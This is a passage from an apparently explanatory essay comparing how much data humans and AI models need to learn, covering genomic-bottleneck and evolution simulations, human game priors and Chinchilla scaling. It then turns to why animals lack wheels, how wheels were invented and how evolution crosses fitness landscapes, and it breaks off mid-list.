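Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill could pass through such a bottleneck. They used a large network to stand for the brain and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. The large network had 636,010 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. Each of its neurons had a label of ten binary digits. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network calculated how strong the connection between them should be. Shuvaev and colleagues then repeated three steps:

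1. Train the large network briefly on the digits.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as it can.
3. Rebuild the large network using only the small one, and start again.

After 500 rounds, a network with 1,973 parameters could generate one 322 times its size that recognised 94 per cent of digits without further training. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and an ordinary trained network gets 98 per cent. With 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still recognised 79 per cent before training. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well in its first games as a fully trained one.

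This inheritance gave networks a better start but did not make them learn faster. On a harder task with colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76 per cent accuracy, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76 per cent through training. A "genome" for recognising digits did not help with recognising clothes, and learning was slightly slower with it.

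Compression did help simulated cheetahs adapt to a change in their environment. Cheetahs trained in the usual way often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs. Those built from a compressed network ran normally from the start, and they adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 per cent stronger. A small genome may be unable to encode tricks that work only in one setting.

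Evolution could not have used this procedure, because each round copied what the large network had learned back into its genome, which no animal can do. Even the 3,500-fold compression is also far less than the nearly 600,000-fold that Zador's figures imply for the human brain.

### Taking away what people already know

A colt shows what it inherited as soon as it stands up. An adult human's prior knowledge is harder to see because it combines inheritance with years of experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured part of this knowledge by changing a game so that it no longer helped players.

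Researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed how the game looked or responded without changing the route to the door. Each version had 120 players, who had to finish as fast as they could without being told the goal.

| Change to the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
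| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can hold the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hide the surfaces, and no two surfaces look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
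| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players. Almost everyone in the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when it looked like a plain block. More general assumptions mattered more. Among the single changes, players did worst when they could no longer assume that anything that stands out is worth investigating. With all the cues gone, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Many others gave up, so 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

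To test whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Removing the objects' meanings, adding decoys or hiding the surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long to learn when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat the same pattern the same way wherever it appears.

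These cues explain only part of people's advantage. Removing them made people about 11 times slower. But on a simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, more than 1,300 times as many. Some of the remaining difference may come from knowledge the experiment left intact, such as knowing that things fall and games have goals. The rest may come from a better way of learning.

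The experiment also can't separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants expect objects to hold together by about two months of age, but don't recognise particular objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that mattered most in the game also appear earliest, so it's plausible that people inherit some of them.

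A strong prior can also mislead. In another game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much.

LLMs now start unfamiliar games with a prior of their own, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. That prior comes from enormous amounts of data, so whether an LLM counts as sample-efficient depends on whether the comparison includes that data or only the data the model needs afterwards.

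### Evolving networks that learn quickly

Inherited rules could make an animal competent at birth or help it learn faster. Shuvaev and colleagues produced only competence at birth, while Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, produced only faster learning.

They looked for the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn changes what natural selection favours. If animals that learn quickly leave more offspring, selection can favour brains that are ready to learn a skill, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned. Midler and Pan Vazquez simulated this as follows:

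1. Start with 100 networks that have random parameters.
2. Train a copy of each network for a short time and measure how well the copy does.
3. Choose parents from the three networks whose copies did best.
4. Give each child its parent's parameters from before training, with small random changes, and repeat.

In one task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Before training, networks from the 4,000th generation did no better than random ones. But they learned the facts after 148 passes through them, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals and only later birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned all these distinctions together.

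The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The evolved networks again started badly, keeping the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. But their movements matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict. Midler and Pan Vazquez saw this as a sign of hidden learning, but they tested for faster training only on the facts about plants and animals.

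Selection may not explain the whole speed-up. The random changes had a standard deviation of 0.01, so over 4,000 generations they could add up to about 0.6 even if parents were chosen at random. The original parameters were all between −0.1 and 0.1, and small networks of this kind often learn faster from larger starting values. A comparison with networks whose parents were chosen at random would show how much selection contributed.

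The evolved networks also learned the same facts on which their ancestors had competed, and each inherited all its parameters with no genomic bottleneck. Evolving them took 40 million training passes (100 networks trained for 100 passes each in each of 4,000 generations) and saved later networks about 1,450 passes each. Animals can benefit from such a long search because evolution has already done it, and every newborn inherits the result without repeating the search.

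### Senses, imagination and practice

In 2026 the debate shifted to whether better comparisons and familiar techniques could explain the whole gap between the data children and language models need. The case that they could rests partly on priors, and partly on the fact that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, a child receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. That is about 15 times as much as a collection of 40 trillion tokens, which holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token.

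*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects this argument because most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Someone looking at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Byrnes adds that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data the senses send to the brain, so if that data made people intelligent, losing it should do much more harm. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people who sign and read, since they also receive far fewer than 200 million words.

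This is strong evidence that people don't need vision for general intelligence, but weaker evidence that they need only words, because a blind child also handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens as a result. Even one per cent of the total would be about 24 trillion bits, about 20,000 times as much as 200 million words contain.

Children can also choose what to learn, whereas an LLM in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. In principle, choosing well could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this probably doesn't explain much of why children need less data, because they often choose badly, for instance by watching the same video hundreds of times.

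Another explanation is that people practise in their heads. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict what its actions will do, then trains partly on the outcomes it predicts. EfficientZero V2, a successor to MuZero, used this method to learn 26 Atari games with about two hours of play on each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, but it beat that benchmark on only 15 of the games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

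Byrnes does not think imagined practice makes the comparison with people any closer. If AlphaZero had learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and simulated the other 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million important. People also stop paying attention to the world while they replay a memory, so they don't have time for millions of extra games. This is an objection to imagination as an explanation of how people learn, but it doesn't matter to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, who only wants to use fewer real games.

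Driving is Byrnes's main example of a task where AI does worse than people even with the same data. He says that no existing general learning algorithm could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. Defenders of current methods reply that such a system might be too big for a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Size might explain why such a system isn't in cars, but not why nobody has demonstrated one in a data centre.

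### How much data more parameters could save

Another possible explanation is the difference in size. Larger networks learn more from each example, and if one connection in the brain is equivalent to about one parameter, the brain is still about 20 times as large as Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model. Perhaps models will become as sample-efficient as people once they are big enough.

Patel tested this idea with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of more than 400 language models, known as the Chinchilla study after the model that DeepMind built from its results:

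L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the next-token loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

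The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. The parameter term is then β/α times as large as the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. Because the data term depends on D^β, the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

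(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original estimates, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, this factor is about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original calculation had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the factor to about 7.1. If a model needed 100 trillion tokens, dividing that by either factor would still leave more than 10 trillion, at least 50,000 times Patel's 200 million.

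The saving is larger for models that don't have the ideal balance of parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues put that balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, but the Llama 3 model described earlier was trained on more than 200, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. For Llama 3, the same formula gives a saving of about 15 times with the original constants and 33 times with the corrected ones. Even the larger saving would leave hundreds of billions of tokens.

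Nobody can train a model with unlimited parameters, and the formula may not hold that far beyond the models it was fitted to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla study's advice on balancing parameters and data. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for models with very few tokens per parameter, as a brain-sized network would have if it were trained only on the words a person encounters in childhood.

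Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained networks on only 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a childhood. With standard methods, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it fitted accidental details of the training text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual, and bigger networks then did steadily better. They extrapolated that a network with unlimited parameters would need 2.3 times less data to match the standard method.

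Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much data. The estimated limit, with unlimited networks of unlimited size, was 5.17 times. The improvement seemed to persist with more data, at least up to the 1.6 billion tokens tested.

These results support Patel's claim that bigger versions of current models won't close the gap. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, meaning their learning follows a formula with different constants. A new training method could change the constants for AI too. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a speculative proposal to train extremely large networks in unusually big steps on a small, varied set of data, in the hope that they will find general rules instead of memorising. Byrnes doubts that brains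 are anything like huge LLMs, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

The two sides also disagree about how much computation a solution would need. Byrnes expects a much better algorithm to exist and guesses that it could train a human-level AI on about one gaming graphics card. His critics point out that imagined practice, larger networks and averaging all reduce the data needed by using more computation. People learn from less data, but the size of that gap can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure how much computation their brains do with the data.

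### Where data are plentiful and where they are scarce

Low sample efficiency doesn't limit what a system can eventually do if it can get as much data as it needs. Programming and mathematics are the clearest cases, because a model can practise on millions of problems with automatically checkable answers. Companies can also spread the cost of training over many users. Patel expects the same for common office tasks, since there are many examples to learn from.

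In 2019 Zador argued that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built much like a brain could match it. He judged that neural networks at the time could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. LLMs have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in both, without a brain's inherited wiring. His argument remains more convincing for physical skills. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

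Computation can make up for missing data only if the system has something reliable to practise on. Kim and colleagues note that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Extra computation can produce more chess games, because the rules determine the result of every move, but it can't produce the results of a new drug trial unless someone already has an accurate simulation of the patients.

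Suppose a new skill takes a person 50 examples to learn and a model 50,000. If the world produces a million examples a year, the model can have enough in less than three weeks, and copies of it can then use the skill everywhere. If there are only 500 a year, as there might be for a rare disease or an unusual kind of negotiation, the person has enough in about five weeks, while the model needs a century. A model whose prior lets it learn the skill from 50 examples in its context would also need only about five weeks.

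## Why animals have no wheels

An animal's inheritance can speed up its learning, but it also limits the kinds of body the animal can grow. People have used wheels for more than 5,000 years, but no animal is known to have grown wheels to travel on. The wheel is therefore the standard example of a useful design that natural selection missed. How much this example supports the argument from different objectives and different searches depends on why animals lack wheels. Some biologists think evolution could not produce them, while others think they would rarely help an animal.

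### What counts as a wheel

A wheel is a part that can turn without limit relative to the rest of the body. An owl's head can turn about 270 degrees, but it isn't a wheel, because the muscles, nerves and blood vessels in the neck can twist only so far before the head has to turn back. Several living things seem to come closer to having a wheel.

| Case | What turns | Does it turn without limit relative to the body? |
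|---|---|---|
| Wheel spider | The whole animal | No, because the body turns too |
| Young planthopper | Toothed strips on the hind legs | No, only about a quarter turn |
| Mussel | A rod in the stomach | Yes, but it stirs food |
| Swimming bacterium | A corkscrew-shaped filament | Yes, and it drives the cell forward |
| ATP synthase | Part of an enzyme | Yes, and it helps to store energy |

Wheel spiders cartwheel down steep dunes in the Namib Desert. *Wind-Powered Wheel Locomotion, Initiated by Leaping Somersaults* describes beetle larvae that leap into a somersault and let the wind roll them. An animal that rolls its whole body needs no axle, so it avoids the hardest part of making a wheel.

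The planthopper's strips of teeth are gears. In *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect*, Burrows and Sutton (2013) filmed the young insects taking off, which takes about two thousandths of a second. Both hind legs swing beneath the body, and if one pushed first, the insect would spin. The gears keep the legs within about 30 millionths of a second of each other. Nerves could hardly synchronize the legs this closely, since one impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. When Burrows and Sutton pulled the jumping tendon of one leg, the other leg moved too, even in a dead insect. But each strip covers only part of a circle. It has 10 to 12 teeth, spaced 8.5 degrees apart, and a full circle would need about 42.

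The best candidate for a wheel among animals is the crystalline style, a rod in the mussel's stomach. Tiny beating hairs called cilia spin it, and it releases digestive enzymes as it dissolves. *The crystalline style of molluscs* describes it as the only known body part in any animal that rotates freely and completely. *Yes, it turns* reports that pearls also rotate as they grow inside oysters, but a pearl has no axle, and its axis can shift.

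Rotation is common at smaller scales. About half of known bacteria have at least one flagellum, a filament that a rotary motor in the cell's surface spins like a propeller. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also contains a rotor, and all known organisms depend on it. Evolution has produced freely turning parts many times, so we need to explain why no animal uses one to move around.

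### Feeding, driving and repairing a living wheel

Richard Dawkins's well-known answer, given in a 1996 newspaper article, is that the wheel may lie on "the other side of a deep valley" (quoted in Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*). The valley is part of a landscape biologists often use to picture possible designs, in which better designs stand higher. Natural selection tends to climb, so it can get stuck on a hill if the way to a higher one leads down through worse designs.

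Live Science contrasts the wheel with the eye, which is useful at every stage of its evolution. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal detect where the sun is. If the patch sinks into a pit, the animal can tell more precisely where light is coming from, and if the opening of the pit narrows, the animal gets a rough image. Biologists have estimated that the whole sequence could take as little as 400,000 years. A wheel that couldn't yet turn would only add weight.

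This argument depends on nobody having thought of a use for half a wheel, which is weaker than knowing that there isn't one. People once made the same argument about half an eye. An early form of a part may also do a different job from the finished one.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, put more weight on how animals are built. He wrote in 1981 that wheels work well but that animals cannot build them because of "structural constraints inherited as an evolutionary legacy". An animal grows from a single cell, and its living parts stay joined by tissue. A wheel has to be separate, which creates several problems:

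- **Feeding.** Blood vessels running into a wheel would twist into knots.
- **Driving.** A muscle works by pulling together the two parts it is attached to, so it can't keep turning a wheel directly.
- **Lubrication.** The surfaces where a wheel meets its axle rub together constantly.
- **Repair.** A wheel wears down at the rim, where new material is hardest to add.

None of these problems looks insoluble on its own. Hair, nails and shell are dead material and need no blood supply, so a wheel could be made of something similar. A cyclist's muscles drive a wheel through pedals and a crank without being attached to it. Knees already have a lubricating fluid. Science Musings (1993) argues that Gould was too pessimistic, because engineers can pass electricity and coolant between fixed and spinning parts, and whatever engineers can do must be possible for nature in principle.

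The crystalline style is better evidence because an animal makes it. The rod contains no cells, so it needs no blood supply. Cilia turn it without muscles, and the animal keeps producing new material as the old dissolves. It therefore avoids most of the problems on the list. But it is soft, sits in a stomach and carries no weight. Cilia could not drive a mouse along the ground, and a wheel that could carry a mouse would have to meet all the requirements at once.

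The evidence on repair is mixed. Planthoppers lose their gears at the final moult, when they become adults. Burrows and Sutton suggest this may be because a single broken tooth makes the gears work less well, and an adult can't replace it by moulting again. They also suggest that adults may be large enough for friction between the legs to do what the gears did. *Completely engaged three-dimensional mandibular gear-like structures in the adult horned beetles* describes beetles whose jaws mesh like gears throughout adult life, so difficulty of repair doesn't always rule out such parts.

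### Soft ground and small wheels

Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist, and Jared Diamond both argued in 1983 that animals lack wheels mainly because wheels suit few natural environments. A wheel compresses the ground along its entire path, while a foot does so only where it lands. The resulting drag on a wheel is five to eight times as great on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as great on sand.

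Obstacles are a bigger problem for small wheels than for large ones. The horizontal force needed at the axle to lift a wheel over a step is

F = W × √(2Rh − h²) / (R − h)

where W is the weight on the wheel, R is its radius and h is the height of the step. For a wheel 10 centimetres across, a pebble half a centimetre high takes a force of about half the weight. A stone of 2.5 centimetres takes 1.7 times the weight, and one of 4 centimetres takes 4.9 times. A step of 5 centimetres, the height of the axle, would stop the wheel however hard one pulled. A cartwheel a metre and a half across would hardly notice any of them. Small bumps are also far more common in nature than large ones, so an animal the size of a mouse would keep meeting obstacles that its wheels could not climb.

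Animals also use their legs to climb, dig, fight and groom themselves, none of which a wheel does. Fish and birds don't obviously lose anything by lacking propellers, either. LaBarbera put the efficiency of ship propellers at around 60 per cent and aircraft propellers at up to about 80 per cent, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for a flexible flapping surface, such as a fish's tail.

Diamond also asked why human vehicles don't have legs. Much of the answer is that legs, which animals use well, are hard for engineers to build and control. From 1999 to 2011, the forestry company Timberjack tested six-legged tree harvesters for ground too rough for wheels, but wheeled and tracked machines remain the norm.

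However, wheels can do better off the road than these figures suggest. *Collision-based energetic comparison of rolling and hopping over obstacles* cites a study in which cyclists and runners used about the same amount of energy on an off-road course, but the cyclists finished much sooner. A bicycle wheel is bigger than most animals, though, and a cyclist can get off and carry the bicycle over a fallen tree.

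Animals that roll offer a partial test of the two explanations. An animal that rolls its whole body needs no bearing or separate part, so the difficulty of building a wheel can't explain why rolling is rare. If the ground is the problem, rolling should occur mostly where the ground is open and hard or slopes steeply. Diamond noted that most known cases come from open, hard-packed places, which supports the view that wheels are seldom useful. But the test isn't decisive, because a rolling animal can't easily see, steer or carry anything, and an animal on wheels might do all three.

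Both explanations could be right. If wheels would help only a few animals in a few places, selection for them would be weak, and moderate difficulties in growing them might be enough to keep them from evolving. Dry salt flats, for example, would suit wheels well, but few animals live on them because there is very little to eat.

### How camels replaced carts

People have also given up wheels after inventing them. In an interview with Castro and Yazdani (2023), *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, the historian Richard Bulliet says that carts, wagons and chariots were common in the ancient Middle East but had largely disappeared by about 500 CE. Camels replaced them. A French traveller in the 1780s remarked that he saw no carts anywhere in Syria.

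Gould argued that Roman roads had fallen into disrepair, and that without them a camel needed less labour and water than an ox cart. If so, the story is direct evidence that wheels do badly on natural ground. But Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, had already rejected the idea that bad roads drove out the cart. He argued that people build roads for wheels, and that the roads declined alongside the wheel without causing its decline. Wagons crossed the Central Asian steppe and the American West without paved roads, and the dry ground of the Middle East suited them better than the mud of Europe.

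Bulliet argues that the camel replaced the wagon because it was cheaper. Judging by the price edict of the Roman emperor Diocletian, moving goods by camel cost about 20 per cent less than by wagon. Nomads bred the camels, which ate desert plants that nothing else could use. A pack saddle also took little wood, which was scarce. The harnesses of the time were too poor for a camel to pull a heavy load, so it carried 300 to 500 pounds on its back.

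His interview with Castro and Yazdani shows how much food and wages matter in such a comparison. Suppose a merchant wants to send 2,000 pounds of goods from Baghdad to Nishapur, a 50-day journey of about a thousand miles. The merchant would need 33 porters, plus their food for the whole journey, or 16 donkeys with four drivers. Six camels could carry the same load with one person leading them, and they can go for days without food.

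If Bulliet is right, the case shows that legs can replace working wheels because of everything else a transport system needs, but it provides little evidence about how wheels perform on rough ground. Natural selection also acts on everything a design requires, including the food it takes to grow and maintain it. The cart also depended on legs, because an ox had to pull it.

Bulliet thinks that pack camels were a better and cheaper way to move goods than wagons, but went largely unused for centuries. They replaced wagons only after new saddles and weapons had made camel-breeding nomads strong enough to control the caravan trade and move into farming areas.

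### Why bacteria have rotors

Neither of the main obstacles to wheels applies to bacteria. Rieu, Krutyholowa and colleagues (2022) point out in *A new class of biological ion-driven rotary molecular motors with 5:2 symmetry* that at this scale diffusion can supply a separate part with what it needs, and a cell in water does not need roads.

Diffusion is the spreading of molecules through their own random motion. The time it takes to cover a distance x is roughly

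t = x² / 2D

where D measures how fast the molecule spreads. For oxygen in water, D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Oxygen therefore crosses a micrometre, about the width of a bacterium, in a quarter of a millisecond, but takes about seven hours to cross a centimetre. The distance is 10,000 times as great and the time 100 million times as great. A living wheel the size of a coin would suffocate without blood vessels, while the rotor of a bacterium never needs any.

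The best way to swim also depends on size. For a swimmer as small as a bacterium, water is effectively so thick that the swimmer stops almost as soon as it stops pushing. A stiff oar that moves back and forth gets nowhere, because the return stroke undoes the forward one. A turning corkscrew avoids this problem because it has no return stroke. For a fish, which can glide between beats, a flapping tail is more efficient than a propeller.

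The flagellum could have evolved from parts that first did other jobs, since parts like those of its motor have other uses in bacteria. Rieu and colleagues describe a family of tiny motors driven by ions flowing into the cell. Each has a ring of five proteins around an axle of two. In the flagellum, several of these motors push on the edge of a much larger ring, which turns the filament. A related motor helps bacteria take in iron and vitamin B12, and another, similar in structure, powers gliding over solid surfaces. Nobody has yet watched the small motors turn, so researchers infer the rotation from their structure and from what they do.

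The base of the flagellum also contains a channel that exports proteins. A close relative of this channel forms part of the needle that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. The needle probably descends from the flagellum rather than the other way around, but it shows that the parts can be useful without a propeller. Biologists call the reuse of an old part for a new job exaptation, and it is the usual explanation for how a structure can evolve when half of it seems useless.

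Rotation at this scale also seems to have evolved more than once. Rieu and colleagues find no sign that the flagellum's small motors and ATP synthase share an ancestor, although ion flow turns both. Archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, have rotating filaments with yet another origin. So evolution can readily produce a rotor when diffusion can supply it and its parts have earlier uses, but a large wheel on land is harder to evolve.

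### From rollers to wheels

The contrast between the eye and the wheel suggests that an inventor must have thought of the wheel whole. Live Science says that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all, and that this is why people invented it so late. Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, propose instead that people reached it by a series of small steps, each of them useful. They place the process in the copper mines of the Carpathian Mountains, perhaps as early as 3900 BCE:

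1. Miners move heavy loads on loose logs. The logs reduce friction, but someone has to keep carrying them from the back of the load to the front.
2. The miners cut sockets under the box of ore to hold the logs in place. The logs now rub against the sockets, but nobody has to carry them, and grooves in the logs hold grease.
3. The grooves widen until most of each log is thin, with a disc left at either end. This is a wheelset, in which the axle and wheels turn together.
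4. About 500 years later, somebody makes wheels that turn separately on a fixed axle, which are easier to steer and less likely to break.

The thinning in the third step helps because of leverage. Alacoque and colleagues derive the force needed to push a cart as

P = mgμr / √(1 + μ²(1 − r²))

Here m is the mass of the cart without its wheels, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), μ is the coefficient of friction between axle and socket, and r is the radius of the axle divided by that of the wheel. For a 100-kilogram cart with μ = 0.3, a plain log (r = 1) takes a push of 294 newtons. Thinning the middle of the log to nine-tenths, a half and a tenth of its original thickness reduces the push to 263, 142 and 28 newtons respectively. Each bit of wood removed from the middle makes the cart easier to push, so a log can be turned into wheels and an axle gradually,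 without any step that makes the cart worse.

Alacoque and colleagues then had a computer follow this path. Their program started with a solid roller and repeatedly made small changes that reduced the pushing force while keeping the structure stiff. It used gradients to choose the changes, much as neural network training does. Two grooves appeared and deepened, the middle narrowed, and after 776 rounds the roller had become a wheelset. The stiffness requirement was essential, because the program made the axle thinner as it gave more weight to the pushing force.

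The simulation shows that such a path can exist, but not that anyone took it. Alacoque and colleagues acknowledge that they started from the known wheel and looked for a starting shape, a goal and conditions that would lead the program to it. They also allowed only shapes that could be turned on a lathe, so every shape was already round. Their historical evidence is more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, which date from about 3600 BCE and seem to have wheels fixed to their axles. They have no direct evidence of rollers in the region.

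Other evidence makes the wheel's origin harder to determine. *Children and innovation* notes that the earliest firm traces of wheeled vehicles date from around the middle of the fourth millennium BCE and are scattered across western Eurasia. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* describes a much older forerunner, the spindle whorl, which is a weight with a hole in it that fits on a stick and keeps the stick spinning while somebody twists thread. If people took the idea of the wheel from spinning thread, its early form served a different purpose from its later one, as may also be true of the parts of the flagellum.

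### What people could do that evolution could not

If engineers reached the wheel through small useful steps, their success depended more on where they started and what they were free to do along the way than on an ability to take large steps that evolution can't.

The log under a miner's load was already a separate object that the miner could improve. An animal has no loose cylinder beneath it, and its legs would have to change a great deal to become one. The miner could also make the parts separately and then assemble them, while an embryo has to grow them joined together. Mussels and oysters can secrete a loose part inside a pouch, but the mussel's part helps it digest food and the oyster's is a pearl, and neither works as a load-bearing wheel.

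Materials probably matter less. Wood is strong and easy to shape, but horn, bone and shell are strong too. A cart's larger advantage is that it doesn't have to keep working while people build or change it. It can stand in a workshop for a month with its wheels off, and if a new design fails, its owner can go back to a sledge. An animal has to feed itself and escape predators at every stage of its growth. Its wheels would have to work from an early age and grow while in use, and each generation would have to do about as well as its rivals with whatever version it inherited.

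People also changed the ground to suit rollers and wheels. Kai James, who worked on the simulation, told Georgia Tech (2024) that rollers work only on flat, firm and level ground and along a straight path. Miners dig tunnels that meet these conditions. The wheelsets on the mugs could hardly turn corners, which mattered little in a straight tunnel but would have been a serious problem in a field. An animal that cleared a road would do much of that work for the benefit of its rivals. Leafcutter ants do clear trails, but the ants that use them belong to the same colony.

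Even people did not always find the wheel worth using for transport. Long before Europeans arrived, craftsmen in Mexico made small animal figures that rolled on wheels, yet nobody there built carts. They understood the wheel and could make one, but they had no oxen or horses to pull a cart.

### Whether evolution produced wheels through people

Some people object that evolution did produce the wheel, because it produced the people who made it. Human beings are part of nature, so on this view natural selection can make anything that a person can make, by first producing people able to make it.

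Whether human-made wheels count as products of evolution is partly a matter of definition. Biologists call a beaver's dam a product of natural selection because beavers that built better dams left more descendants, so selection shaped the building behaviour itself. But wheels are only about 6,000 years old, and whole societies have done without them, so selection is very unlikely to have shaped people to make them. It shaped hands and brains that were useful for other things, and people used these to search for designs in their own way. If the products of that search count as products of evolution, then so do aircraft and LLMs, and it no longer makes sense to ask how evolution differs from engineering.

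But the objection is right that an outer process, here natural selection, can produce an inner one that reaches designs the outer process never reaches directly. The same could be true of training. Gradient descent may be unable to find some useful design in a network's parameters, yet an AI system it has trained might write a program that contains the design. A limit on what training can build therefore does not necessarily limit what AI can eventually have.

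### What the wheel example supports

The wheel shows that a design can be useful, and simple enough for a carpenter to make with an axe, yet absent from animals. Evolution may have no way to reach it from existing bodies, it may be too hard to grow and supply with nutrients, or it may be useful only on ground that somebody has levelled. So an ability's absence from animals doesn't show that it is hard to produce or useless.

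That helps explain how a machine might do something no animal does, but it doesn't show whether a machine can do without something all animals have, which is the main point Sutton and Karpathy dispute. The example can even be a reason not to dismiss continual learning. If a search can miss a useful design, LLMs may lack continual learning because training has no good route to it, and they might be much more capable with it.

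The history of the cart is also compatible with Sutton's view. For thousands of years, people or animals had to pull wheeled vehicles, and Sutton could say that LLMs depend on human knowledge in the same way. Karpathy's supporters could reply that engines eventually replaced the ox. The history of carts doesn't settle whether AI will follow the same course.

There is also no reason to assume that intelligence resembles the wheel. No animal has large wheels, but many animals learn, plan and solve problems, so evolution could clearly produce at least some kinds of intelligence. The wheel example can't show whether evolution missed other kinds, or whether an AI system can do a job for years without learning as an animal does. Answering the second question would take a direct comparison, like the year-long office test described earlier.

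## Which designs natural selection, engineering and training can reach

Dawkins placed the wheel beyond a deep valley, using a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Biologists have since measured small parts of real fitness landscapes and worked out how often populations cross valleys. Their results suggest that valleys trap evolution less often than the picture implies. But evolution might take impossibly long to climb some landscapes that have no valleys.

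### A landscape with two genes

Each point in a fitness landscape is a genotype, a particular combination of gene versions, and its height is that genotype's fitness. Two points are neighbours if a single mutation leads from one to the other. Suppose two genes have old versions, a and b, and new versions, A and B. The original genotype, ab, has a fitness of 1, and AB has 1.01, but Ab and aB have 0.99. Each mutation is harmful without the other, so a valley separates ab from AB.

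Interactions like this are common. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment on a bacterial enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic. Five mutations together make the enzyme much more effective, and they can occur in 120 orders. Researchers made all 32 combinations and found only 18 orders in which resistance rose at every step. Each of the other 102 includes at least one step that doesn't raise resistance, but evolution could still reach the best version through any of the 18.

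### How likely a harmful mutation is to spread

If every route leads downhill at first, a population can still cross by luck. A harmful mutation occasionally spreads to everyone because its carriers happen to leave more offspring. In a haploid population, where each individual has one copy of each gene, a new mutation spreads to everyone with probability

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the population size and s is the mutation's effect on fitness. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, use this standard formula. In a population of 1,000, it gives:

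- about 0.02 for a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent
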